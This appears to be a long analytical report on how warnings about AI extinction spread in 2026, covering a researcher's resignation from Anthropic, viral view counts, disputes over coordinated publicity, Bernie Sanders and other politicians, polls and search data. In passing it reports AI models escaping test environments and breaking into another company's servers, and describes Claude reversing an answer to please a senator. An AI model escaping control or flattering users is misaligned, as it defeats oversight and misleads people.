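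The summer's incidents are more directly relevant to Coxon's claims. When Wired asked him why his posts had spread when so many similar ones hadn't, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a similar explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face dried the ground out, as did impressive achievements such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People outside the industry had begun to wonder whether they ought to care about AI.

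This is plausible, since people who read in July that AI models had broken into another company's servers had some reason to listen in September when an insider said worse could follow. But the letter from 1,100 employees also came after the escape, and it had far less effect than Coxon's resignation even though its signatories were far more senior, so incidents can't be the whole explanation. A letter about pacing is harder to retell than the story of a young man who quit a well-paid job and said his colleagues think their work could kill everyone. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton then publicly supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Readers therefore didn't have to choose, as they normally do, between a whistleblower and a company that denies everything.

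Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this name to a process in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When some people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily for others, who begin to find it likely and talk about it themselves. Some also join in because they would look foolish or heartless if they didn't.

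A related model, the information cascade, shows how sensible people can end up agreeing on very little evidence. Suppose people say one after another whether they think a danger is real. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time, and hears the earlier speakers' opinions but not their hunches. The first two have a hunch that the danger is real and say so. The third has a hunch that it isn't, but with two equally reliable opinions against one, it is sensible to agree with the first two. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may end up agreeing because of two hunches. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and in that case everyone who copies them is wrong as well.

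Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against his warning. In a cascade, a small early accident, such as which popular account reposted him first, could also explain why his warning and Sharma's differed in reach. But this explanation would fit any viral post. It accounts for why Coxon's warning kept spreading, but not for why it started to spread.

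The theory is also about how people come to believe things, but people can spread a post without believing it. X tends to show people more of the posts that get replies, including angry ones. Quinnipiac's figure for worry later that month was only slightly above Verasight's from 2025. If the repetition had convinced tens of millions of Americans, the polls should have shown a much larger increase.

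### The dispute over coordination

Some commentators concluded that the reaction was too large and too fast to be spontaneous. The Daily Wire called it "an op" and suggested that Anthropic was behind it, hoping to frighten the government into regulations that would shut out its competitors. The article relied partly on Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three advocacy groups, Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, were among those who reposted Coxon in the first 15 minutes. All three groups, or in one case a sister organisation, had received grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. The grants came to about $5 million over several years.

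The grants are documented, but they are weaker evidence than The Daily Wire claimed. Few donors fund work on AI risk, so almost any three groups in the field are likely to share one. Their staff follow news about Anthropic as part of their jobs, and the Journal's story was already out when Coxon began to post. A shared donor also doesn't show that Anthropic planned anything. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Daily Wire itself admitted that it looked like self-sabotage for the company to tell everyone its product might kill them.

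The same article cited Brian Chau, who called Coxon a political operative because he had found Coxon's photograph on the website of a British organisation called Newspeak. The photograph shows that Coxon had some connection with the group, but not what he did there. Goertzel made a more careful case a week after the resignation. He argued that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined either company, and that an organised network with media experience had helped him choose the timing. He also thought that Coxon's fear was heartfelt, which is compatible with his having had that help.

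Lambert's reading is the most persuasive of these. He calls the episode "an opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the idea that it was a mass political campaign, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected such a response. Coxon had certainly arranged the Journal's exclusive in advance. Lambert suspects that he also used group chats that morning to tell advocacy groups and ask them to spread the word, which is normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made everything look better planned than it probably was. Lambert offers no proof of the group chats, but he has no reason to protect the message, because he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

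A more specific allegation followed on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces the publication's own summary, which identifies the firm as DEY. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. The conservative site RedState covered the story the next day in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). Although "receipts" in that title suggests documents, the summary relies on what unnamed sources told Pirate Wires.

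Two weeks before the report about DEY., Baier asked Coxon on Fox whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and he said no. The two accounts may not conflict, because Coxon could have resigned on his own and accepted a publicist's help only after waking up to hundreds of calls from journalists. The claim about Soares would be harder to reconcile with the denial, because the firm could only have arranged overlapping interviews if it knew the date beforehand. That claim comes from a single anonymous source.

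Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, responded to talk of a fake grassroots campaign by pointing out that no such campaign can produce 100 million views in a day. If one could, the industry would already have used one to improve its image. Build American AI, which pays creators for posts favourable to the industry, belongs to a political network with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and nothing it has paid for has come close to that many views. This is a good argument that money or planning alone wasn't enough, but it doesn't rule out that they helped, since a few well-timed reposts in the first 15 minutes may matter a lot to a post from an account with few followers.

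The movement's history also supports Obsolete's argument. Advocates had wanted every earlier resignation to go viral. They had donors, group chats and friendly accounts in 2024 as well, but Leike got only 6.1 million views. Coordination better explains what a publicist can arrange, such as an exclusive in a national newspaper and an interview with Anderson Cooper, than it explains a hundred million views.

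Even if DEY. booked every interview, Fox and CNN would still count as independent channels. A publicist can suggest a guest, but the network decides whether to invite him, and nothing in the allegations suggests that anyone paid for airtime. An undisclosed fee of the kind Sabine Hossenfelder said she had turned down would compromise that independence. If the allegations are true, some of the credit for the coverage belongs to the movement's professional help. The allegations also gave people who disliked the warning a reason to dismiss it. President Trump and an adviser were describing criticism of AI in general as a plot, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*.

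### The weeks afterwards

Most of the views came within about two days. The count passed 115 million on the first full day and 150 million around the second, then took roughly three more days to reach 169 million, a rate of about 6 million a day. The Daily Wire said that tens of millions more people were seeing the post every hour. That can't have been true for long, if it ever was, because at that rate the last 19 million views would have taken less than two hours.

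Journalists stayed with the story longer than X's users did, but their focus shifted from AI to Coxon himself. In the first two days they wrote about whether AI could kill everyone and why the people building it thought so. By 15 September Goertzel was writing about Coxon's past and his friends, and on 25 September, 17 days after the resignation, RedState ran a headline about whether he had told the truth about his publicist. Someone who read only the later articles would have learned more about a quarrel over public relations than about the risk of extinction.

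It is unclear whether any pollster asked people if they had heard of Coxon or his warning. The answers would measure the episode's reach better than any view count, because they would also include people who saw him on television or heard about him from a friend. The September polls on AI and human survival measured worry, and OpenAI's further disclosures that month could have alarmed people who had never heard of Coxon.

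## Politicians and their followings

Within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who agree on very little, both said publicly that the danger alarmed them. Hardly anyone follows either senator for news about AI. If their followers listen to them on this subject too, politicians could bring the warning to non-specialists whom campaigners rarely reach through their own channels.

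### Two theories of how people pick up political views

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wrote the classic study of how political ideas spread, *The People's Choice* (1944). From May to November 1940, they interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month to find out what changed people's minds during a presidential campaign. Radio and newspapers changed surprisingly few votes, and voters mentioned conversations more often than either. About a fifth of the voters had recently tried to win someone over to their political ideas or had given advice when asked. The researchers called these voters opinion leaders and found that they followed the campaign more closely in the press and on the radio than other voters did. They concluded that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who pay less attention, a process that became known as the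 two-step flow of communication.

The opinion leaders of Erie County were neighbours and workmates rather than politicians. Someone who follows Sanders may trust him but can't discuss the warning with him in person. A follower who watches his video and then tells a friend about it is closer to an Erie County opinion leader. For AI, the two-step flow predicts that the warning will reach people who never read about the technology, and that many of them won't be included in a politician's view counts because they hear it from a friend. The warning may also change as it is passed on, for example from "AI could kill everyone" to "Bernie thinks those companies are out of control".

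Another idea is that people adopt the positions of politicians they already support. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz made the best-known case for it in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that had questioned the same voters several times. If voters chose candidates for their policies, those who disagreed with their candidate on an issue should have stopped supporting that candidate once a campaign made the issue prominent, but few did. In the American election of 2000, for instance, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore did not. As voters learned the candidates' positions, many adopted the view of the one they already preferred.

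An earlier experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, *Party over Policy* (2003), showed how strong this tendency can be. Cohen gave students either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even the harsh proposal when told that Democrats supported it, and they thought they had judged it on its merits.

This theory predicts that Sanders's supporters will worry more about AI once they learn that he is worried, even if they never hear why an AI system might turn on people. His view would then be the main reason some of them tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity. Their concern could weaken if they later came to trust politicians who had no interest in the subject.

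### Sanders from July 2025 to September 2026

In July 2025 Sanders, an independent who twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, talked about AI mainly as a threat to workers. In a Gizmodo interview that month, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and worried about lonely people befriending chatbots. He mentioned the possibility of humans losing control only in his seventh of nine answers, and attributed the fear to "very, very knowledgeable people" he had spoken to. Gizmodo still put the doomsday scenario in the headline, so people who read only the headline learned of the scenario but not that most of the interview was about wages and loneliness.

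Bernie Sanders appeared at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025 with Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous scientist to warn of extinction from AI. In *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, Combs reported almost nothing from the event except the discussion of jobs. Hinton argued that people who lose their jobs to AI will have no others to go to, and that the billionaires building it haven't understood that workers without wages can't buy their products. A reader of the article could learn that Hinton was worried about AI without learning that he thinks it might wipe out humanity.

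Soon afterwards, Sanders set out eight groups of questions for Congress in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He started with the billionaires who control the technology, then covered jobs, democracy, friendships with chatbots, the environment and war. The last group was about whether humans could lose control of the planet, which he illustrated with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

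Sanders became blunter about AI in 2026, the year he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Early that year he made a video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade. On 19 March he published a nine-minute video in which he questioned Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Six days later, at the press conference for his and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt data center construction, he said that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being "and even our very survival as human beings on this planet". Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* treats the bill as an attempt to unite people who dislike AI for different reasons.

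On 29 April Sanders hosted a panel of four researchers, two of them joining from China, on "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". He livestreamed the discussion from the Capitol for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). He compared AI to a runaway train with no brakes and asked the panel whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

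In August, Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause in AI development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) first reported the letter. In it, as published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, he holds the companies to their earlier promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. He made the same demand in an Instagram video, as ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026) reported from India.

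On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Coxon resigned five days later, and the next day Sanders responded that even AI's developers admitted it could put humanity's future at risk, the Associated Press reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He also scheduled a bipartisan session for 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, Common Dreams reported.

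| Date | What Sanders did | Where loss of human control or extinction came in |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Interview with Gizmodo | Seventh of nine answers |
| Late 2025 | Article in The Guardian | First paragraph, then the last of eight groups of questions |
| 19 March 2026 | Video with Claude | Privacy and data centers were the main subjects |
| 25 March 2026 | Data center moratorium | Last of five dangers in one list |
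| 29 April 2026 | Panel at the Capitol | Title of the event |
| August 2026 | Letter to three companies | Main subject |
| 3 September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Main subject |
| 9 September 2026 | Post about Coxon | Main subject |

Over 14 months, Sanders went from raising existential risk near the end of his remarks on AI to raising it at the beginning. So what his followers have heard depends on when they were listening. Someone who stopped paying attention in January 2026 would think of him as a critic of AI companies who worries about jobs.

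### Views and followers

Sanders has had more than ten million followers on each of two X accounts since the early 2020s. Many people must follow both, and some followers have stopped using X or live outside the United States. His followers, like the combined subscribers of ControlAI's partners, are a potential audience, and only some of them see any given post.

The best audience figure for Sanders's work on AI is for his video with Claude. Aiello (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*, reported about 2.6 million YouTube views after five days. That is about 325 times the total for all videos on ControlAI's own YouTube page in 2025 and early 2026, and nearly one and a half times the views of the *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored. A senator can evidently draw more viewers than a campaign group's own channel without spending much.

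But AI in Context's first two videos each drew more views than his, although they had months to collect them. Even if each of his video's 2.6 million views had come from a different adult in the United States, only about one adult in 100 would have seen it. Coxon's count on X was far larger, but it included people who only scrolled past.

More awkwardly for campaigners, few of the millions who watched Sanders warn about AI in the video can have learned from it that AI might end the human race, because he asked Claude about data collection, political manipulation and data centers. IBTimes UK (2026) reports his argument that technology companies have used political money to block regulation, and describes Claude reversing its answer after he challenged it. Critics concentrated on that reversal. Techdirt pointed out that a chatbot's replies reveal little about chatbots, and Reddit users discussed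 whether Claude was simply telling the senator what he wanted to hear.

The Philadelphia Inquirer described the video with Ladish about superhuman AI as viral but gave no view count. That video would make a better comparison with advocates' own videos, because the subject is the same and Ladish appears in both.

The April panel was long, but a typical viewer could have heard the central claim, and who had endorsed it, before leaving. About seven minutes into a recording of the event, Sanders read out the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, and repeated its opening phrase. On average, viewers of Michaël Trazzi's most-viewed podcasts watched 12 percent of the running time, which for this panel would be nine minutes.

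Sanders's rallies on other subjects suggest why people follow him. In 2025 he and Ocasio-Cortez drew crowds of more than 30,000, by the organisers' count, to rallies in Denver and Los Angeles against the political power of billionaires. The largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI, drew about 200 people. The rallies show how many of his supporters the safety movement has never reached, though they don't show that a Sanders rally about extinction would draw similar crowds.

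A fair test of the subject's appeal would compare the views of a politician's video on extinction with those of his ordinary videos on health care or wages after the same number of days. If the extinction video did about as well, his followers would at least not be avoiding the topic. If it did much better, the view count alone wouldn't show whether his followers were fascinated or people who already follow AI had come from elsewhere to watch.

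### What his followers hear

Sanders nearly always raises the danger of extinction alongside other complaints. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. It covers the July escape of OpenAI's models, the use of AI to create new viruses, and prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking the ban, but it doesn't use the word "extinction". A supporter who read it would learn that the machines are dangerous and that very rich people are to blame, but might take the danger to be anything from computer crime to the end of the world.

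Senator Bernie Sanders is more explicit in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his Senate office. He cites Hinton's view that there is a real chance AI could wipe out humanity, but only after covering deepfakes, electricity bills and scarce water. Speakers often build up to their most serious point, so putting the gravest danger last doesn't necessarily play it down. The order matters more in writing, where many readers never reach the end.

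Sanders also adapts his message to his audience. He wrote *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* for Fox News, whose readers mostly vote against his allies, and opened with jobs and a ride in a driverless car. Conservatives fear losing their jobs too, so this was probably the best way to get a hearing, but it meant that the Fox readers he reached saw his argument about work first.

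Sanders has an advantage over campaign groups because he mixes warnings about existential risk with other concerns. A commenter on the Transformer article about AI populism argued that people can believe him on existential risk because they know he isn't trying to drum up business for technology companies. Many left-wing sceptics think talk of extinction is advertising, meant to make the products look powerful. The commenter thought that Sanders's concern for the environment, which many safety advocates regard as a distraction, makes him seem more sincere. This fits Lenz's finding that trust in the politician came before agreement on the issue. It also implies that advocates who use Sanders's arguments won't automatically gain his credibility.

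### Whether the warning would outlast Sanders

Sanders is 85, so his influence over the American left will soon pass to others. Writing in Transformer in April 2026, Shakeel Hashim doubted that they would continue his warnings about extinction. He called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Environmental groups and unions have more members and lobbyists, so they will usually win when the coalition has to choose between priorities. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium, Sanders spoke at length about existential risk, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Hashim expects her to lead left-wing populism after Sanders and asked whether safety would remain part of it.

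If supporters take their views from leaders, relying on politicians to spread the warnings has a serious weakness. A voter who worries about extinction because Sanders does has no particular reason to keep worrying once Ocasio-Cortez talks only about electricity bills. Voters could keep the belief if they learned the argument behind it, but a politician's short video isn't a good way to teach that argument.

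Campaign money has already put Sanders and the safety movement on opposite sides. Understanding AI reported that in a Democratic primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who want a pause. Sanders's supporters were therefore hearing both that AI might kill everyone and that some of the best-funded people who agree were working against their candidates.

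Events since April count against part of Hashim's argument. Casar, who is nearly half a century younger than Sanders, put his name to the September bill. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, responded to Coxon by calling protection against "these existential risks" one of the defining political questions of the time, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Other progressives have thus begun to repeat the warning themselves. Even so, Common Dreams, which strongly sympathises with Sanders and Casar, described their effort as "a relatively lonely fight" in Washington. Senator Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, had called the data center moratorium "idiocy" that would help China. Democratic leaders were giving voters no single message in 2026, and voters who preferred Warner had a respectable reason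 to ignore Sanders.

### Objections from the left

Some critics would be glad if Sanders's warning didn't outlast him. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the April panel and attacked them one by one. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher who had admired Sanders for his work on labour.

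Hanna mainly complained that the panel mentioned the harms AI is already causing only in passing. Sanders brought up jobs and data centers, then spent most of the time on a catastrophe that Hanna considers imaginary. He relied on famous researchers such as Hinton and, in Hanna's view, neglected the people who study actual harms. Bender added that Sanders went from saying something might happen to saying it was happening, and that he ignored the many scientists who reject the idea.

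Maréchal objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons exist, she said, and everyone who discusses them understands that people decide whether to use them. The panel talked as if a future machine would make the decisions, which in her view takes attention away from the people who build AI, deploy it and profit from it. Bender thought the idea of a treaty was also confused, because governments make promises about their own conduct in nuclear treaties, while an AI treaty would have to bind private companies.

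Bender's point about treaties is the weakest of these, because governments do make such promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to control what private chemical companies do. Hanna's complaint fits the panel better than it fits the rest of Sanders's record. Seven of the eight groups of questions in the Guardian article were about something other than losing control of the planet, and Maréchal herself praised a press conference at which Sanders and union leaders talked about work. He also holds the industry responsible, since he rarely mentions the danger without blaming oligarchs. Bender noticed this too, but thought it made the message more insidious by persuading Sanders that he was fighting the companies.

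Whoever is right about AI, the podcast also affects how far Sanders's warnings reach. Bender and Hanna speak to people on the left who distrust technology companies, many of whom would otherwise be likely to listen to Sanders. These people hear commentators they trust say that he has fallen for nonsense. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and workers, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". A politician's followers also listen to other opinion leaders, and some will side with them over the politician.

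Campaigners who build a broad coalition may also lose some of the people who already believed them. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, went to a protest in Britain in February 2026 that a safety group and a left-wing group had organised together. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and disliked supporting what felt like a general protest against big technology companies.

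### Conservative reactions to Sanders

Conservative commentators often attacked Sanders instead of the warning. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) mocked him for treating a chatbot's answers like sworn testimony. HotAir's *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025) attributed his position to a socialist dislike of new machines, but conceded that he might have a point about jobs. The April panel drew heavier criticism because of its Chinese guests, and anyone who knew of it only from these reactions would have thought it was an argument about China. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Fox News reported that he was facing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial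 board called his plan for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

Research suggests that a partisan messenger may do harm. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson ran experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign, reported in *Polarizing Cues* (2012). He told some people that John McCain or Barack Obama supported a bill, and named no candidate to others. A candidate's support did little to win over members of his own party, but it turned members of the other party against the bill. If the same held for AI, Sanders's support would turn Republicans against the movement while winning over few Democrats.

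YouGov found that conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity hardly changed between 2023 and September 2026, while liberals' rose steeply. So far, then, the polls don't show Sanders driving conservatives away from the warning. If he had, their concern should have fallen, unless alarming news raised it by about as much. The split is more consistent with liberals following leaders they trust than with conservatives turning against the warning. But Sanders said little about extinction before July 2025, and two polls three years apart can't show whether liberals' concern rose before or after he took up the subject.

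Nicholson's subjects were also judging bills, and Sanders's opponents have mostly attacked his bills and his guests. A Republican can believe AI is dangerous and still think a pause would give China the lead. A partisan messenger may therefore reduce support for his policies more than he reduces belief in the danger.

### Cruz, Hawley, Bannon and Beck

Leaders on the right could prevent a split by giving the warning themselves, and a few have. Lichtenberg reported that Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's resignation. Cruz chairs the Senate committee that handles most technology bills and has generally argued for light regulation, so few people would suspect him of repeating a left-wing talking point. But his remark was short, and the story was already widely covered. Conservatives who heard the remark had probably heard about Coxon first, perhaps from his interview with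 Bret Baier on Fox.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, talks about AI more often, but mostly about other dangers. Asked about the risks in February 2026, he said that Americans losing paid work was "at the top of the list". At a conference in Washington, he said that child safety was the most immediate concern and that his constituents were very worried about electricity bills, Understanding AI reported. He also spoke favorably of the Sanders moratorium, which he thought reflected "the real concern people have". In 2025 he had introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require tests for loss of control over advanced systems. Voters who listen to Hawley hear that he worries about jobs and children, but they would have to follow legislation closely to know about this bill.

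Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, has gone furthest. In October 2025 he joined Hinton, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in signing a petition against the reckless development of superintelligence, according to Combs. Axios reported that he and Sanders had also united in opposing data centers. Glenn Beck, a conservative radio host, signed a declaration of AI priorities that Bannon and Sanders also signed. Bannon and Beck each talk for hours every week to large audiences who tune in for politics. Because a signature reaches only the people who hear about it, their broadcasts would be much better evidence of what their listeners hear about AI risk. An analyst could search the transcripts to find out how often they mention extinction and how often they mention jobs or surveillance.

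Agreement about AI can easily hide a difference, as a column on Beck's site shows. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a supporter of limited government was surprised to share the senator's alarm, and argued that the real divide was between citizens and "the systems built to control them". That sounds like a fear that governments and companies will use AI to watch people, which Sanders also raises. The two can therefore agree without either persuading the other's followers that machines might take over.

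Conservative news sites probably carried the warning more directly than these politicians did. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, published in The Daily Wire, put Coxon's extinction claim in the headline and mentioned no Democrats. Its readers could consider the warning apart from their opinion of Bernie Sanders. The same site later called the episode an operation.

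Republican voters also have a more powerful leader to follow than Bannon or Beck. Trump has kept regulation light and dismissed criticism of AI as a plot, so Republicans who take cues from politicians hear two opposing messages. If most follow the president, as Lenz's theory would predict, that could explain why two famous broadcasters had no visible effect on conservatives as a whole.

### Lawmakers in Britain

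British campaigners have concentrated on recruiting many lawmakers rather than relying on one famous politician. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and members of the House of Lords had backed a ControlAI statement citing the danger of extinction and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The supporters came from several parties, which makes it harder for voters to see the issue as partisan.

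The list is strong evidence that the warning has reached Parliament but weak evidence that it has reached the public. A lawmaker can sign after a private briefing and never mention it to constituents, and members of the Lords have no constituents. Few backbenchers have a following nearly as large as Sanders's. Local newspapers and newsletters might spread the message further, but the number of signatures doesn't show whether they did.

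Coxon's resignation prompted some British politicians to speak up as well. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, Lichtenberg reported. Statements like these reach the public mainly through news coverage, so their audience is largely that of the news outlets.

### Who is in a politician's audience

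A senator's followers are a much better audience for campaigners than the subscribers of a channel about AI risk, because they didn't sign up out of an interest in AI. They did sign up out of an interest in politics, however. Most Americans don't follow any senator, and those who do tend to read more news and hold firmer views than their neighbours. They resemble the opinion leaders in *The People's Choice* more than the people who depended on those leaders. Sanders's followers were therefore more likely than average to have already come across the warning in a newspaper or on television.

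His post about Coxon probably reached fewer new people than the size of its audience suggests. The resignation was already national news, and X had shown Coxon's posts more than 100 million times overnight (Huamani gives this figure as people rather than views). Many followers who saw the senator's reply on X must have already seen the original. The posts and videos he published before September had less competition, especially on Instagram and YouTube, where supporters might easily have missed the arguments on X.

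Politicians also respond to what the public already cares about. Axios concluded from the proposed ban that Sanders believes there is an audience eager for tougher action on AI. If he is right, part of the growth in concern preceded and encouraged his warnings. El-Sayed was running for office and had good reason to pick subjects that voters were already raising. A simultaneous rise in politicians' warnings and public worry therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

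In early 2026, Sanders said at Stanford University that Congress and the American people had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming, Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*. The people least likely to know are those who follow no politicians and read little news. They will hear about extinction from Sanders only if one of his followers mentions it in conversation, which platforms do not count.

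## Searches, news coverage and turnout

Google records searches, newspapers archive their articles, and organisers and reporters count marchers. Unlike surveys of prompted concern, these records measure attention that people showed without a pollster raising the subject. Searches can also reflect conversations that no platform counts, as when someone hears from a friend that AI might kill everyone and looks it up. But searches, articles and marches about AI often have nothing to do with extinction.

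### Searches and page views

Google Trends, a free tool for following what people search for, doesn't report how many searches there were. It takes a sample of all searches, works out what share of them contained a term each week, and sets the highest week to 100:

Interest = 100 × (term's share of searches that week ÷ its share in its highest week)

If "AI extinction" rose from 2 of every million searches in a quiet week to 40 in its highest week, the graph would climb from 5 to 100. A rise from 2,000 per million to 40,000 would produce the same graph, so a spike shows that interest grew but not whether thousands or millions of people were interested. Adding a familiar term such as "climate change" to the graph gives a sense of scale, though a rare term may then round down to zero in most weeks.

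Searches about existential risk from AI peaked in spring 2023, around the time of the open letters and Hinton's departure from Google, and then fell back towards their earlier level. Searches about algorithmic bias and copyright were higher after that spring than before it, so people had not lost interest in AI's problems in general. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast interview with Nate Soares with the remark that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". The remark was an impression, and it suited an interview with someone who was still talking about the risk, but it fits the earlier fall in searches.

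It is unclear whether anyone has published search figures on extinction from AI for July to November 2026. If searches for "AI extinction" jumped in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation and returned to their June level by October, people were probably curious about a news story. If searches settled above the June level, people had become interested in the warning itself. Searches for "superintelligence" would be harder to interpret because Meta gave that name to its AI division in 2025, and some people searching for it are looking for jobs there.

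A sharp rise in searches does not always reflect public concern. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports that searches for both terms jumped on 5 June, apparently in 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. A European Commission consultation on AI rules, which one reply suggested as the cause, fits poorly because it opened a day after the jump and lasted about six weeks. Curiosity usually fades gradually, so such an abrupt rise and fall looks more like automated searching or a change in how Google counts searches. A comparison of May with July alone would have appeared to show a surge in public concern.

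*Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* compared searches for AI with searches for sports, celebrities and other popular topics, and found only YouTube and American football ahead of AI. But someone who types "ChatGPT" into Google usually wants to open ChatGPT, and may never have wondered whether AI is dangerous.

Wikipedia publishes counts of page views, which makes it easier to judge the size of an audience. In *AI Ate the Future*, Poleg added up the views of 20 articles on future-facing topics and found that the artificial intelligence article's share rose from 28.4 percent in 2019 to 41.0 percent in 2025. The share would rise this much if views of the AI article grew by about 75 percent while total views of the other 19 stayed the same, or if views of the AI article stayed the same while the others' total fell by 43 percent. AI already had more than a quarter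 of the views three years before ChatGPT came out, and page views don't distinguish people worried about AI's future from students looking up its history.

Daily views of Wikipedia's articles on existential risk from AI and on Coxon would be much more useful, because a reader has to choose to open an article, unlike a post on X. But both Google and Wikipedia data may undercount interest, since people can now ask a chatbot instead.

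### News coverage

The obvious measure of news coverage is the share of articles about AI that mention extinction from AI, but this share and the number of such articles can move in opposite directions. If a newspaper ran 10 extinction stories among 200 about AI one year and 20 among 1,000 the next, the share would fall from 5 percent to 2 percent, even though readers would have twice as many chances to see the warning.

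Counting articles by keyword is also error-prone. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reported on a London march whose organisers wanted state controls on AI and data centers. A search for "AI" and "extinction" would find that article because of the name of a climate group, but would miss an article that quoted only Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives". Correcting these errors requires reading at least a sample of the articles.

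Republished stories also complicate article counts. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered a small protest for the local television station KTVU, and a sister station in Orlando, Florida, republished the story on its website. A database would probably count two articles, which overstates how many journalists thought the protest worth covering, but the second article does add readers in Orlando.

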